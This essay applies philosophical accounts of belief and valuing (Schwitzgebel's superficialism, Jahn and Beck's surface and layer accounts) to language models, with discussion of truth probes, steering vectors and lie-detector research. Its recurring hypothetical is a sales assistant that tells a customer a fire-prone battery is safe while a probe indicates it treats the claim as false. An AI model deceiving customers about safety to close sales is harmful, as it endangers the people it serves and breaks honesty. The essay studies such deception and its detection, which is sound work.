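# Superficialism about valuing and the evidence from inside AI models

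## The question and the ideas it depends on

Superficialism is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it takes to have a mental state such as a belief or a value. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, defends it for belief in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, and his earlier paper, *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012), applies the same kind of account to attitudes in general, including valuing. On this view, to value kindness is to tend to act, feel and think as someone who values kindness does. The underlying machinery matters only because something has to sustain those tendencies. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a difficult case for the view because researchers in the field of interpretability can study the computations inside a model directly, and they sometimes find an internal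 state that conflicts with what the model writes.

Suppose a company that sells home batteries uses a language model as its online sales assistant and instructs it to close as many sales as it can. A customer asks about the risk of fire, and the assistant answers, "This battery is safe." An engineer at the company has attached a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state, and the probe classifies that sentence as one the model treats as false. The engineer wants to know whether the assistant values the sale above the customer's safety. Is the probe's result enough to answer that question, or is it only part of the evidence?

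In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) built something close to this. They simulated a model working as a salesperson over several turns of conversation, and found that they could improve the trade-off between honesty and sales by altering the model's internal states. They wanted to know how a model lies and how to control its lying. What such a model values is a different question, which depends on some philosophical distinctions as well as on the engineering.

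### Dispositions and representations

A disposition is a tendency to do, feel or think something if certain conditions hold. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023), a paper on what valuing is, uses the example of sugar, which tends to dissolve if someone puts it in water. A sugar lump has this disposition even if it never gets wet. So a claim about dispositions is a claim about what would happen if certain conditions held, and any single conversation reveals very little of that. The battery assistant's dispositions include what it would tell a customer who planned to install the unit beside a child's bedroom, and what it would tell an auditor.

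It can be hard to say which dispositions a thing has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses a fragile glass that will not break when struck because it is inside protective packing. Some philosophers hold that the glass still has the disposition to break when struck, and that the packing masks it. Others hold that it has only a narrower disposition, to break when struck without the packing. An instruction to sell is a bit like the packing. The assistant may have a disposition to warn customers, which the instruction masks, or it may only have a disposition to warn them when nobody has told it to sell. Both descriptions fit what the assistant would do with the instruction and what it would do without it, but they differ in which of those facts they count as part of its character. That difference matters a good deal if the assistant's values consist in its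 dispositions.

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, usually something outside it. Representationalists think that having a belief or a desire means having the right internal state. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, representationalists require such a state to carry information, have content that can be assessed as accurate or inaccurate, be able to cause things, and play a particular role in the system. A simple example of an internal representation is the road map stored in a car's navigation unit. The map can be wrong about the roads, and the unit's directions depend on it.

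The role matters as much as the content. A navigation unit might store the same line twice, once as an existing road and once as a planned one, but it should send drivers down only the existing road. Likewise, a belief and a wish can have the same content but play different roles.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model works with long lists of numbers between reading words and producing them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains for the company's Claude models. The model computes these lists in stages called layers, each working on the output of the one before. An activation is the list computed at one layer for one piece of text. People cannot read activations by eye. Developers try to decode them because, according to Anthropic, decoding tools can reveal information that a model has but does not express in its output.

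A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on statements like "China is bigger than the Vatican", label each one true or false, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. Friedman and Duede stress that the probe never has access to the sentences. Strictly, then, the engineer has learned only that the activations for "This battery is safe" resemble those that the model produces for false statements. That resemblance can mislead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many existing probes respond strongly to other properties that happened to correlate with truth in their training data, such as whether an answer complies with an instruction. The philosophical question remains even if we suppose that the probe in the invented case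 has no such fault and that the model really does treat the sentence as false.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) obtained such vectors by comparing a model's activations when it showed a trait with its activations when it did not. Injecting the vector for sycophancy made the model flatter the user. Because steering changes the computation instead of only reading it, as a probe does, it can test cause and effect. The engineer could add a vector associated with honesty and see whether the assistant starts to mention fires.

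### What a trait consists in, and what is evidence for it

Schwitzgebel often compares belief with personality. His blog post *Superficialism about Belief* (2020) uses the example of extraversion. Extraverts tend to enjoy parties, talk a lot, seek out company and feel energized by meeting new people. Some arrangement in the brain produces this pattern, and it would be interesting to know which. But on his account, being an extravert consists in having the pattern, whatever produces it.

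If neuroscientists found the arrangement and built a scanner that picked out extraverts almost without error, the scan would be excellent evidence. But someone who passes the scan and yet, year after year, dreads parties, avoids strangers and is happiest alone is not an extravert. An alien with the whole pattern would be an extravert even if it had no brain to scan. A fact is constitutive of a state if the state consists in it, and evidential if it only makes the state more or less likely. Making evidence stronger does not make it constitutive. Schwitzgebel's definition of superficialism explicitly requires that the surface facts make it the case that someone has the belief, not just that the two sets of facts vary together.

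Many conditions work the other way round. Having malaria consists in being infected with a parasite, and fever and chills are evidence of the infection. An infected person can feel fine, and a fever can have another cause. A doctor who finds the parasite in a blood sample has found the malaria itself, not just something that helps predict the patient's temperature.

Jahn and Beck argue that philosophers have mostly failed to notice that they need to choose between treating valuing like extraversion and treating it like malaria. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface account, valuing something is having enough of the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. On the layer account, it is having an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable and causes those dispositions. The dispositions are then evidence of the value, a role that internal states have on the surface account.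 Both accounts are compatible with everything the engineer observes, but they differ on which of those things the value consists in.

In ordinary cases the choice makes no practical difference, because the inner state and the outward pattern go together. In a reply to a reader of the blog post, Schwitzgebel places the practical disagreement in cases where they diverge. The battery case is not yet one of these, because the probe's result conflicts with only one sentence, not with a pattern. Schwitzgebel also counts cognitive dispositions as part of the surface, such as a tendency to draw one inference and not another. Suppose the assistant, when asked to plan a hospital's power supply, leaves this battery out without comment. Then the probe's result matches part of the surface, and the conflict is between two of the assistant's dispositions, one to reassure customers and another to plan around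 the danger.

### Belief, lying and value

The engineer may be inclined to make three separate claims: that the assistant knows the battery is dangerous, that it is lying about the danger, and that it cares more about money than about people. Evidence for one may give very little support to the next.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes a claim. It uses working criteria instead, and meeting any one of them is enough. One criterion is that the model did well on training text that it could not have predicted well without absorbing the claim. *Did you lie?* (2026), which also evaluates lie detectors, explains that belief is hard to determine because different states of belief can produce identical behavior.

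Role-play adds another difficulty, because a model can speak as a climate scientist in one conversation and as a conspiracy theorist in the next, which makes it unclear whose beliefs one is asking about. Von Klinski and colleagues stipulate that a model's default belief is what it consistently says in its ordinary role of helpful assistant when it has no incentive to lie, and they check this by sampling five answers to each question. By that standard, the battery assistant believes the battery is unsafe if the same model, given the same product information but no sales target, keeps saying so. This standard defines belief as a disposition, so even researchers who want to read belief from the activations use behavior to decide whether they have read it correctly.

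On the traditional definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines, a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends that person to believe it. The statement may in fact be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre that the entry cites, a prisoner tries to mislead the guards by naming a cemetery as his comrade's hiding place, and the comrade happens to be there. An actor who speaks false lines on stage is normally not lying, because the actor does not intend the audience to believe them. Similarly, if the battery assistant thought it was in a rehearsal with no real customer, it could say something it believed false without lying. A truth probe can give evidence about whether the assistant believes its statement, but not about whether it intends anyone else to believe it.

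Experimenters tend to use thinner definitions of lying. Huan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a lie when the prompt was "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?", although a user who asks for a falsehood and gets one has not been deceived. Von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts the default belief, including role-play, because users see the same false content either way. That is sensible if the aim is to catch false output, but a "lie" in these studies may involve no intention to deceive, and without that intention it is a poor guide to what the model cares about. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, includes a check that gets a little closer to the ordinary notion. The researchers removed the pressure to lie, for instance by taking the model out of its persona, and then asked it about its earlier answer. The model's reports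 of having lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases.

A truth probe is even less suited to detecting values, because it is built to detect beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), points out that believing that it is hot outside and desiring that it be hot outside are very different states, which explain different actions. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, draw a similar line between representing an ice cream as cold, which describes it, and representing it as good, which evaluates it. The "unsafe" that the probe detects is likewise a description of a battery rather than an evaluation of it.

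Proof that an assistant lied wouldn't show what it values either. Most people think it right to lie to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding, and such a lie comes from caring about someone. The battery assistant might say what it does because it ranks sales above safety, or because it follows whatever instructions its operator gives. In the second case, it would have warned the customer just as readily if the operator had asked it to. The truth probe could give the same reading in both cases.

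### Two answers

One answer to the engineer is that internal evidence settles what the assistant values. This fits the layer account, since if valuing is having a certain representation, finding that representation is finding the value, as with the parasite. But even on the layer account, the engineer has not found a value yet, because representing the battery as unsafe is different from representing sales as worth more than safety. Friedman and Duede raise a further problem of method, arguing that researchers cannot tell what kind of mental state they have found without studying the system's behavior across many contexts. Someone could accept that and still hold that the value is the inner state, just as doctors might need symptoms to know which parasite to look for.

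The other answer is that the value consists in the assistant's dispositions, and internal evidence bears only on those. The probe then matters for what it implies about other situations, such as whether the assistant would admit the risk to a fire inspector or recommend the same battery for a nursery. If the assistant robustly acted, and was robustly disposed to think, as a system that valued safety would, there would be no further fact for a probe to detect. This answer can still treat the probe as strong evidence, because most of the situations that matter to the engineer have not happened, and an internal reading may predict what the assistant would do in them better than another hundred sales transcripts.

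## What superficialism claims, and what counts as the surface

A superficialist about some property holds that superficial facts about a thing entirely determine whether it has that property. Schwitzgebel uses "determine" to mean that the superficial facts constitute or ground the property. He uses "superficial" for some class of facts that people can readily observe, as opposed to deeper ones that take more work to find. The definition leaves open where the surface ends. One superficialist about cats might hold that a robot is a cat if it looks and acts enough like one. Another might count internal organs as part of the surface, and so deny that the robot is a cat but accept a copy of a cat with the right heart and kidneys, whatever its DNA.

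As with the scanner for extraversion, even a perfect match between the surface and something deeper would not settle which of the two the state consists in. If exactly those people who have the pattern of a belief also had a certain sentence stored in their brains, a representationalist could still say that the belief is the sentence, and a superficialist could still say it is the pattern.

### Three surfaces

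Schwitzgebel's running example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Philosophical behaviorists count only what a thing does and would do, including what it says, as the surface. On their view, even a creature of solid balsa wood would have the belief if it always acted and reacted exactly as a person with the belief does. Presumably no such creature is physically possible, but the example shows how little internal structure matters to behaviorists.

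Interpretivists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that to believe something is to be properly interpretable as believing it. Whether an interpretation is proper depends only on facts about behavior and environment, so the balsa creature passes on this view too. Philosophers disagree about how much interpretation adds. Curry, an interpretivist, argues that dispositionalism needs it to remain a tenable superficial theory of belief. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, a reply to critics of his book on belief, Krzysztof Posłajko asks another interpretivist whether interpretation helps make beliefs what they are or only makes them harder to ascribe than a property like being a boulder. A dispositionalist could accept that it only makes them harder to ascribe.

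Schwitzgebel himself counts more as part of the surface. He includes behavioral dispositions, such as the tendency to call the dungarees hideous if asked and to refuse to wear them, and phenomenal dispositions, which are tendencies to have certain conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of a pair. He also includes cognitive dispositions, such as the tendency to think less of a friend's taste after seeing the friend in plaid dungarees. On his view, having the belief is nothing more than having this pattern of dispositions robustly, across a wide variety of situations.

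He explicitly excludes neural states and low-level functional architecture. He also excludes causal history, except where a thing needs a certain history to have the dispositions. On this view, neither a language model's circuits nor its training is part of what it believes. An activation, described as a list of numbers, is below the surface. It is harder to say whether an unspoken thought that researchers decode from those numbers is also below the surface.

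### How the cognitive terms drop out

Cognitive dispositions look like a weak point. If part of believing that dungarees are hideous is a tendency to form a low opinion of a friend's taste, then the account explains one mental state by mentioning another. Appealing only to behavior doesn't solve this because, as Roderick Chisholm argued in the 1950s, what a belief makes someone do always depends on their other beliefs and desires. Suppose Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has some idea of the way.

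Schwitzgebel's answer is Ramsification, a technique that he takes from David Lewis. The idea is to define all the mental terms at once, by their places in a single network. A toy version needs only two of them, the belief about dungarees and the low opinion of the friend's taste. First, write down how they connect with each other and with behavior and experience:

- Someone with the belief tends to call plaid dungarees hideous and to feel revolted by them.
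- Someone with the belief who sees the friend in a pair tends to form the low opinion.
- Someone with the low opinion tends to stop asking the friend for advice on clothes.

Call this little theory T(b, o), where b stands for the belief and o for the opinion. Then replace both names with variables. A person has the belief if

∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and the person is in state x].

In words, there are two states that connect with each other, with behavior and with experience as the theory describes, and the person is in the one that takes the place of the belief. This version replaces the words "belief" and "opinion" with placeholders and otherwise refers only to behavior and experience. A serious version would need an enormous number of variables, and Schwitzgebel claims only that such words can be eliminated in principle.

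The formula requires that there be states x and y, but it constrains them only by what they lead to, so very different internal architectures could satisfy it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who defend representationalism on the basis of cognitive science, also read Schwitzgebel's cognitive dispositions as ultimately dispositions to act and feel.

Schwitzgebel's superficialism is more ambitious than his original theory. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he said he was not trying to reduce talk of beliefs to talk of something else. He wanted to explain when one can ascribe a particular belief to a particular person, and he could freely mention the person's other beliefs in doing so. Superficialism as he now defines it requires the reduction, because otherwise the surface would contain further beliefs whose own nature remained unexplained.

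### All else being equal

Hardly any of these dispositions appears every time. A person who finds the dungarees hideous may keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who is proud of a new pair. So each disposition holds only when all else is equal, or under unstated conditions. Some apparent exceptions are part of the pattern. Someone might wear plaid dungarees to repel a suitor, and the tendency to do so is part of finding them hideous.

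Such a clause can't rescue every attribution, because it excuses behavior that doesn't fit only when the rest of the pattern largely holds. In the 2000 paper, Schwitzgebel discusses Joe, who knows there is beer in his fridge but hides the fact from a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Joe's silence is excused because he still goes to the fridge when he wants a beer and would be surprised to find it gone. If Joe sincerely denied having any beer, understood the question and was under no outside pressure, we would expect other parts of the pattern to be missing too, and would conclude that he doesn't realize the beer is there.

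Containment is a useful test, but Schwitzgebel admits that it more or less restates what "all else being equal" means, which is that an exception is harmless if it leaves the generalization broadly accurate. He thinks scientific generalizations are loose in the same way. For example, rivers erode the outside bank at a bend, unless they are frozen. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he adds a rough limit by rejecting any excuse that would make the generalization useless.

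The battery assistant's sales instruction may be an excuse of this kind. If the assistant calls the battery safe only while selling, but otherwise plans around the fire risk and answers inspectors truthfully, its sales talk looks like Joe's silence about the beer. If it also recommends the battery to hospitals when it isn't selling anything, the deviation extends beyond sales, and it becomes much less plausible that the assistant believes the battery is dangerous.

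### Do intuitions support the view?

Schwitzgebel's first defense is that superficialism gives the right answers about imaginary cases. In one, a creature whose architecture and internal representations are as different from ours as possible sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees while snooping on our internet. It recoils in horror and exclaims something in its own language. It would buy a pair only as a joke, it thinks less of any human or alien who chooses to wear them, and its feelings match its behavior. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to find it natural to say that the creature believes plaid dungarees are hideous.

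He then reverses the case and imagines a person whose architecture is as similar to ours as possible but who lacks the dispositions. This person has no inclination to avoid buying the dungarees or to agree with a friend who calls them hideous, and is not hiding anything or acting a part. He thinks we would deny that this person has the belief, despite the architecture.

The 2012 paper describes a version of the reverse case closer to what interpretability researchers might find. A twenty-second-century brain scanner finds that a woman called Andi has a stored sentence translating as "giraffes are born six feet tall". But if asked, Andi would say that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall. If she saw a picture of a giraffe the height of a man, she would assume it was not a newborn, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her the true height. Schwitzgebel thinks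 people would ordinarily say she lacks the belief, despite the stored sentence.

These verdicts seem right, and they count heavily against a theory on which belief requires a particular kind of hardware, but they count less against some other rivals. A representationalist who also requires the inner state to play the right causal role can agree that Andi lacks the belief, since her stored sentence has almost no effects. The same representationalist can count the alien as a believer if something inside it represents dungarees and guides its reactions. Schwitzgebel anticipates this. For any such theory, he would look for the largest mismatch it allows between the inner state and the pattern, and then ask which we would do better to follow. He expects the answer to be the pattern, but he hasn't checked each theory, and the smaller the mismatch, the less obvious it is what people's intuitions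 would be.

Posłajko raises a different objection. He grants that people apply the word "believes" on superficial grounds, but thinks they then infer an inner state that causes the behavior. If so, the alien case shows when people use the word, but not what they take belief to be. His evidence is that we say people act as they do *because* of what they believe. Schwitzgebel replies that a glass can break because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition. Posłajko still finds the causal reading simpler, since it lets "because" mean the same thing in psychology as elsewhere, though he allows that the idea of hidden inner causes may be peculiar to Western culture. Schwitzgebel suspects that the everyday concept of belief includes both dispositions and inner causes. That seems plausible, but it means we can't use intuition to decide which to keep.

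### Schmelief

The second defense is practical. We care what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees because we want to know what to buy for her birthday, or what she privately thinks of a boyfriend who wears them. We care about her deep architecture only insofar as it supports reactions and thoughts like these. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2017) argues more generally that when the facts don't settle how to classify something, such as whether a conscious robot would be a person, we can choose the classification that best serves our interests and values. So the practical defense is partly a proposal about how to use an important word.

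Schwitzgebel supports the proposal with a thought experiment. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has exactly the same dispositions to act, think and feel, but a different deep architecture, so a strict representationalist might say that Jordan only "schmelieves" it. We would then want a third word, "lululieve", for what Trina and Jordan have in common. We would use it for new acquaintances, whose architecture we hadn't examined, and it would be the more useful word for most ordinary purposes. Schwitzgebel concludes that lululieving is what we meant, or should have meant, by "believing" all along.

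This makes a good case that we need the shared word, but it is less clear that the shared word is always the more important one. "Sweet" covers both sugar and saccharin, which is enough for most cooks, but a diabetic needs to know which is in the cake. Likewise, a surgeon planning to operate on Jordan's brain would want to know that she schmelieves, and engineers who edit a model's activations are in a similar position. Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that the surgeon is interested in the machinery that supports the belief, not in the belief itself, but this reply relies on the judgment about our interests that the argument was meant to support. In 2000 he expected a representational approach to work as well or better in some contexts, but in a later chapter, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he held that we should be dispositionalists rather than representationalists about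 belief.

### In-between cases

Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and argues for it sincerely and often. But on the first day of term, black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does, and the bias affects her grading. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is capable than she would for a white applicant. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

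Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman would say that Juliet believes the races are intellectually equal, because belief goes with reflective judgment. Gendler calls the automatic reactions "alief" to distinguish them from belief. Schwitzgebel objects that judgment and habit are too entangled to separate this way, since habits often respond to evidence and considered judgments often don't. David Hunter's approach would give Juliet the racist belief and treat her as alienated from it, which leaves out her sincere conclusions and the side she would take in any argument. Saying that she switches between the two beliefs leaves it unclear what she believes while mowing the lawn, and it doesn't explain how she can have a racist reaction at the very moment she is judging that the races are equal. Schwitzgebel thinks that saying she simply believes both things invites confusion.

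He considers Juliet an in-between case, and compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job. One can tell a child who wants to play games on it that it is stable, and a friend who needs to print a dissertation that it isn't, but to describe it carefully one has to say when it crashes. Similarly, "yes" may be a good enough answer for someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, and "no" for a black student deciding whether to take her class.

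Being in between is different from being unsure. In an example from the 2000 paper, Geraldine sincerely denies over lunch that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. Saying that she is 60 percent confident would misdescribe her, because she is quite confident in some situations that he smokes and in others that he doesn't. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know her dispositions across all these situations, no question remains about what she really believes. A brain scan might explain why her dispositions split this way, but it could not reveal that one side was her real belief.

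### Belief*

Whether language models believe anything depends on which surface one chooses. A behaviorist who requires bodily action will say that a system confined to text never could, while one who accepts linguistic dispositions may say that it does. For Schwitzgebel it depends on whether the system has conscious experiences of the right kind, and he expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. People will want to talk about what these systems think in the meantime. So he defines belief*, pronounced with the asterisk if one can manage it, which requires the behavioral dispositions, and the cognitive dispositions that one can characterize through behavior, but no experience. A language model has the belief* that P if, roughly:

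- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks directly;
- it frequently does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or professes ignorance of it, and rarely denies what plainly follows from P given its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and Q matters for the text to come, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later;
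- all this is fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

The fourth condition describes an internal state only by what it would help the model write. Interpretability research could therefore provide evidence that a model meets the condition, even though the state's format doesn't affect whether it does.

Schwitzgebel found that the models of early 2025 were often inconsistent. In March, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed the elements in the right order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. When asked whether waffles are better than eggs, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes gave opposite answers and sometimes declined to express a preference unless pressed. He thought it was probably wrong to say the models had beliefs* on such matters, though their answers were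 very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

Both models are now well out of date, and the mistake about manganese is a poor guide to current ones. The waffle example is more interesting for the question of values, because the problem there was the lack of a settled preference about breakfast, which learning more chemistry would not necessarily fix.

Posłajko would require more of a system, again without looking inside it. He imagines a robot that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and uses its "beliefs" to reach goals that someone else has set, something like a chatbot combined with a Roomba. If the robot has no motivations or plans of its own, he thinks a superficialist can reasonably doubt that it believes anything, because it has too few of the dispositions that normally accompany belief. On this version of superficialism, the engineer could not establish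 what the battery assistant believes before asking what it wants, since having beliefs would already require some wants.

On Schwitzgebel's complete view, even a model with perfectly stable beliefs* would not fully believe anything unless it were conscious. He thinks feelings of surprise, confidence and doubt, along with inner speech, are a crucial part of what we care about when we ascribe beliefs. If someone acted as though dungarees were hideous but secretly felt delight at every pair, it would be hard to say they believed dungarees were hideous. Behavior and experience are both important parts of the pattern, so an entity that had only the behavior could be at best an in-between case, as Juliet is for a different reason. But he accepts that intuitions about such beings probably diverge, and he doesn't strongly object to defending a purely behavioral surface on practical grounds.

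He also expects the asterisk to disappear in ordinary speech. If someone secretly moves the pills a nursing robot left in a drawer, and the robot goes back to that drawer, people will say it thinks the pills are still there, because that explains why it went there. He predicts that people will eventually regard the question of whether it "really" believes this as a philosopher's quibble.

### Valuing

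The 2012 paper gives a general account of attitudes based on stereotypes. According to Schwitzgebel, to have any attitude, from fear or love to valuing, is primarily to have dispositions that match the stereotype for that attitude well enough and in the right respects. The stereotype is the cluster of properties that people would regard as characteristic of the attitude. Some attitudes have extra conditions; for instance, nobody can know something that is false.

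On this account, valuing one's marriage includes being disposed to say that one values it, but also putting time into working through tensions without resentment, being willing to compromise one's career, and feeling alarm if one's spouse seems to be drifting away. A spouse who complains that someone doesn't value the marriage enough is complaining about this pattern. What people say about their own values is a minor part of it, so a language model's statement that it values honesty would not count for much by itself. Schwitzgebel applies the same standard to himself. He says that he values family over work, yet he leaves for work early, comes home late, and is more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. He concludes that he "kind of" thinks family is more important.

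Schwitzgebel also uses an alien case for valuing, in which visitors from the star Beta Hydri trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum without hesitation. They feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when such a trade succeeds, and they daydream about going home loaded with molybdenum. We know nothing about their biology, but we still find it natural to say that they value molybdenum over gold. Schwitzgebel adds that much the same dispositions make it true that they *want* molybdenum more and that they *believe* it to be more valuable. So on his account the line between believing and valuing is blurry for beliefs about what is good, but fairly sharp for plain factual beliefs, such as that a battery can catch fire.

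One could define valuing without requiring experience, as belief* does for belief, but the definition would leave out more. Believing that Paris is the capital of France involves very little feeling, whereas alarm, pride and disappointment are a large part of valuing a marriage. A model without experiences would therefore be further from the full pattern for valuing something than from the pattern for believing an ordinary fact.

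Excuses also work differently for belief and valuing. Joe's stinginess explains why he keeps quiet about the beer, so his silence is no reason to doubt that he believes it is there, but it is a very good reason to doubt that he values hospitality. Similarly, an instruction to close sales might excuse the battery assistant's false statement when the question is whether it believes the battery is dangerous. But its readiness to hide the danger whenever someone tells it to sell is part of the pattern that counts against its valuing the customer's safety.

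## Valuing as a pattern of dispositions or as a state beneath them

A person can lose most of the dispositions associated with valuing something and still sincerely say that they value it. Jahn and Beck give the example of Barak and his partner, Abby. At first Barak works hard to resolve tensions, shares in the ups and downs of Abby's life and takes her needs seriously in his decisions. Over the years, work wears him down, he loses touch with his closest friends and his health gets worse. He begins to forget Abby's needs and sometimes lacks the strength to work through a quarrel. When they talk about how much he has changed, he tells her that he still values their partnership. Eventually he becomes seriously depressed and loses almost all of the dispositions he started with, but he would still say the same thing if asked.

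Whether he would be right depends on what valuing is. On the surface account, valuing the partnership is having the characteristic dispositions "to a sufficient degree". Jahn and Beck mean dispositions to act, to feel, and to deliberate in certain ways, such as giving a partner's needs special weight. A person can fall short by lacking too many of them, by lacking one of these three kinds altogether, or by having them so weakly that they rarely show. On the layer account, valuing the partnership is having a mental state that represents it as valuable, and someone could have that state without the dispositions.

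### Barak's three stages

Both accounts imply that Barak values the partnership in the early years. On the surface account, he values it simply because he has the dispositions. On the layer account, he values it because he has the representation, and the dispositions are evidence of that representation.

On the surface account, it is unclear whether Barak values the partnership at the time of the conversation. He is still willing to work on the relationship, but he has lost several of the other dispositions or has them only weakly. People who accept the account could disagree about how much of the pattern is enough, and about whether valuing is all-or-nothing. A layer theorist would most likely say that he values the partnership, since his sincere statement and his remaining dispositions are both evidence of the representation.

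Once he is severely depressed, he has almost none of the dispositions, so on the surface account he no longer values the partnership. A layer theorist can say that he still does, and can cite his sincere assertion as sufficient evidence that the representation remains. Many epistemologists treat a sincere "I believe that p" in much the same way.

This last verdict depends heavily on taking Barak at his word. That seems reasonable for a man with years of devotion behind him, but much less so for a language model, which may write "I value honesty" only because its training made that sentence likely. So a layer theorist who wants to know what a model values needs another way to find the representation, which makes probes attractive.

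One could try to avoid the choice by requiring both the representation and the dispositions, but Jahn and Beck see little reason to do so. The combined account would deny that the depressed Barak values his partnership, so it would not satisfy people who think he does. Jahn and Beck think it would also lose the practical advantages of looking only at the surface.

### Is the depression only a mask?

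Suppose a drug cured Barak's depression and all his old dispositions came back. We would naturally say that he had them all along and that the depression masked them, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Even a surface theorist could then say that he never stopped valuing the partnership.

Jahn and Beck reply that they use a simple analysis of dispositions. On this analysis, having a disposition just means that the person will, or is likely to, respond in a certain way if a certain condition holds. They can therefore distinguish the disposition to give Abby's needs special weight from the narrower disposition to do so *while not depressed*. Barak has lost the broader disposition, which they think is the one that matters for valuing. They admit that a surface theorist could choose the narrower one instead. In that case, they say, the example can be changed to a man who isn't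 ill but whom life has left so broken that he has few of the relevant dispositions.

The reply preserves the distinction between the accounts, but it also shows that we can't use the surface account to judge a case until we decide which conditions to write into the dispositions. Schwitzgebel gives some guidance in his early paper on belief. He excuses a host who fails to offer a guest a beer because he has momentarily blacked out, since a blackout is a narrow circumstance and we can infer little from it about what the host would do the rest of the time. By that standard, a week of flu would excuse Barak. A depression that lasts for years and affects nearly everything he does is much harder to treat as an exception.

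Deleting the sales target from the battery assistant's instructions is the equivalent of giving the depressed person the drug. The assistant's behavior would change immediately and perhaps completely. That would not show that the assistant valued honesty all along, because a sales target only gives it an incentive to lie, whereas depression disables a person. People who value honesty stay honest despite such incentives.

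### What the underlying state could be

The layer account is really a family of theories, because a state can represent something as valuable in more than one way. It could be like a belief, which represents how things are, or like a desire, which represents a goal. Jahn and Beck discuss three versions:

- Michael Smith holds that valuing something is believing it valuable, which he understands as believing that we have a normative reason, one that really does count in favor of acting.
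- Gilbert Harman holds that valuing is a particular kind of desiring, but adds that he is unable to say much about which kind.
- David Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it.

Lewis's version separates values from cravings. If a smoker longs for a cigarette but wishes she didn't, she desires to smoke but doesn't value smoking. On this view, a man who feels little for his neighbors but wishes he cared about them more does value caring about them.

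Researchers would look for different things inside a model depending on which of these theories they accepted. On Smith's theory, they would look for a belief with evaluative content, such as the belief that there is good reason to warn a customer about fires. They would also have to show that the model takes this as a reason for itself to act, and doesn't merely represent it as something people tend to say. On Lewis's theory, they would need to find a state about the model's own desires, so a vector that tracks which of two tasks a model prefers would at best be a candidate for the lower-level desire. Harman's theory gives them very little guidance on what to look for.

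None of the three theories has to be a layer account. If believing and desiring are patterns of dispositions, then so are believing that something is valuable and desiring to desire it. Jahn and Beck read these theories as leaning toward the layer account mainly because representationalism is the orthodox view of beliefs and desires.

Samuel Scheffler's influential account is even harder to classify. He says that valuing something involves at least four elements: a belief that it is good or worthy, a susceptibility to various emotions about it, a disposition to experience those emotions as appropriate, and a disposition to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. The word "involves" leaves open whether valuing consists in these elements or merely tends to come with them. Scheffler also allows that readers who don't share some of his other views could drop the belief and keep the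 rest, which would bring his account very close to the surface account.

### Do AI agents have desires?

If valuing is a kind of desiring, an account of valuing depends on what desires are. On a popular dispositional view, held by Robert Stalnaker among others, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Timothy Schroeder calls this the standard theory of desire but rejects it. His own account centers on the brain's reward system and treats a desire as an underlying state that typically causes tendencies to act.

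In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask what different theories imply about language agents, which combine a language model with text files recording what the agent has observed, what it wants and what it plans to do. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants run on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. The table shows what each theory, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe it, implies about this agent.

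| Theory of desire | What wanting the party requires | Does the agent want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism without conscious experience | Tending to act in ways that would bring the party about if one's beliefs were true | Yes |
| Interpretivism | Behavior that makes good sense on the assumption that one wants the party | Yes |
| Dispositionalism with conscious experience, as in Schwitzgebel | Tendencies to act, think and feel | Borderline at best, if the agent isn't conscious |
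| Hedonic theory | A tendency to feel pleasure when it seems that the party is happening | No, if the agent isn't conscious |
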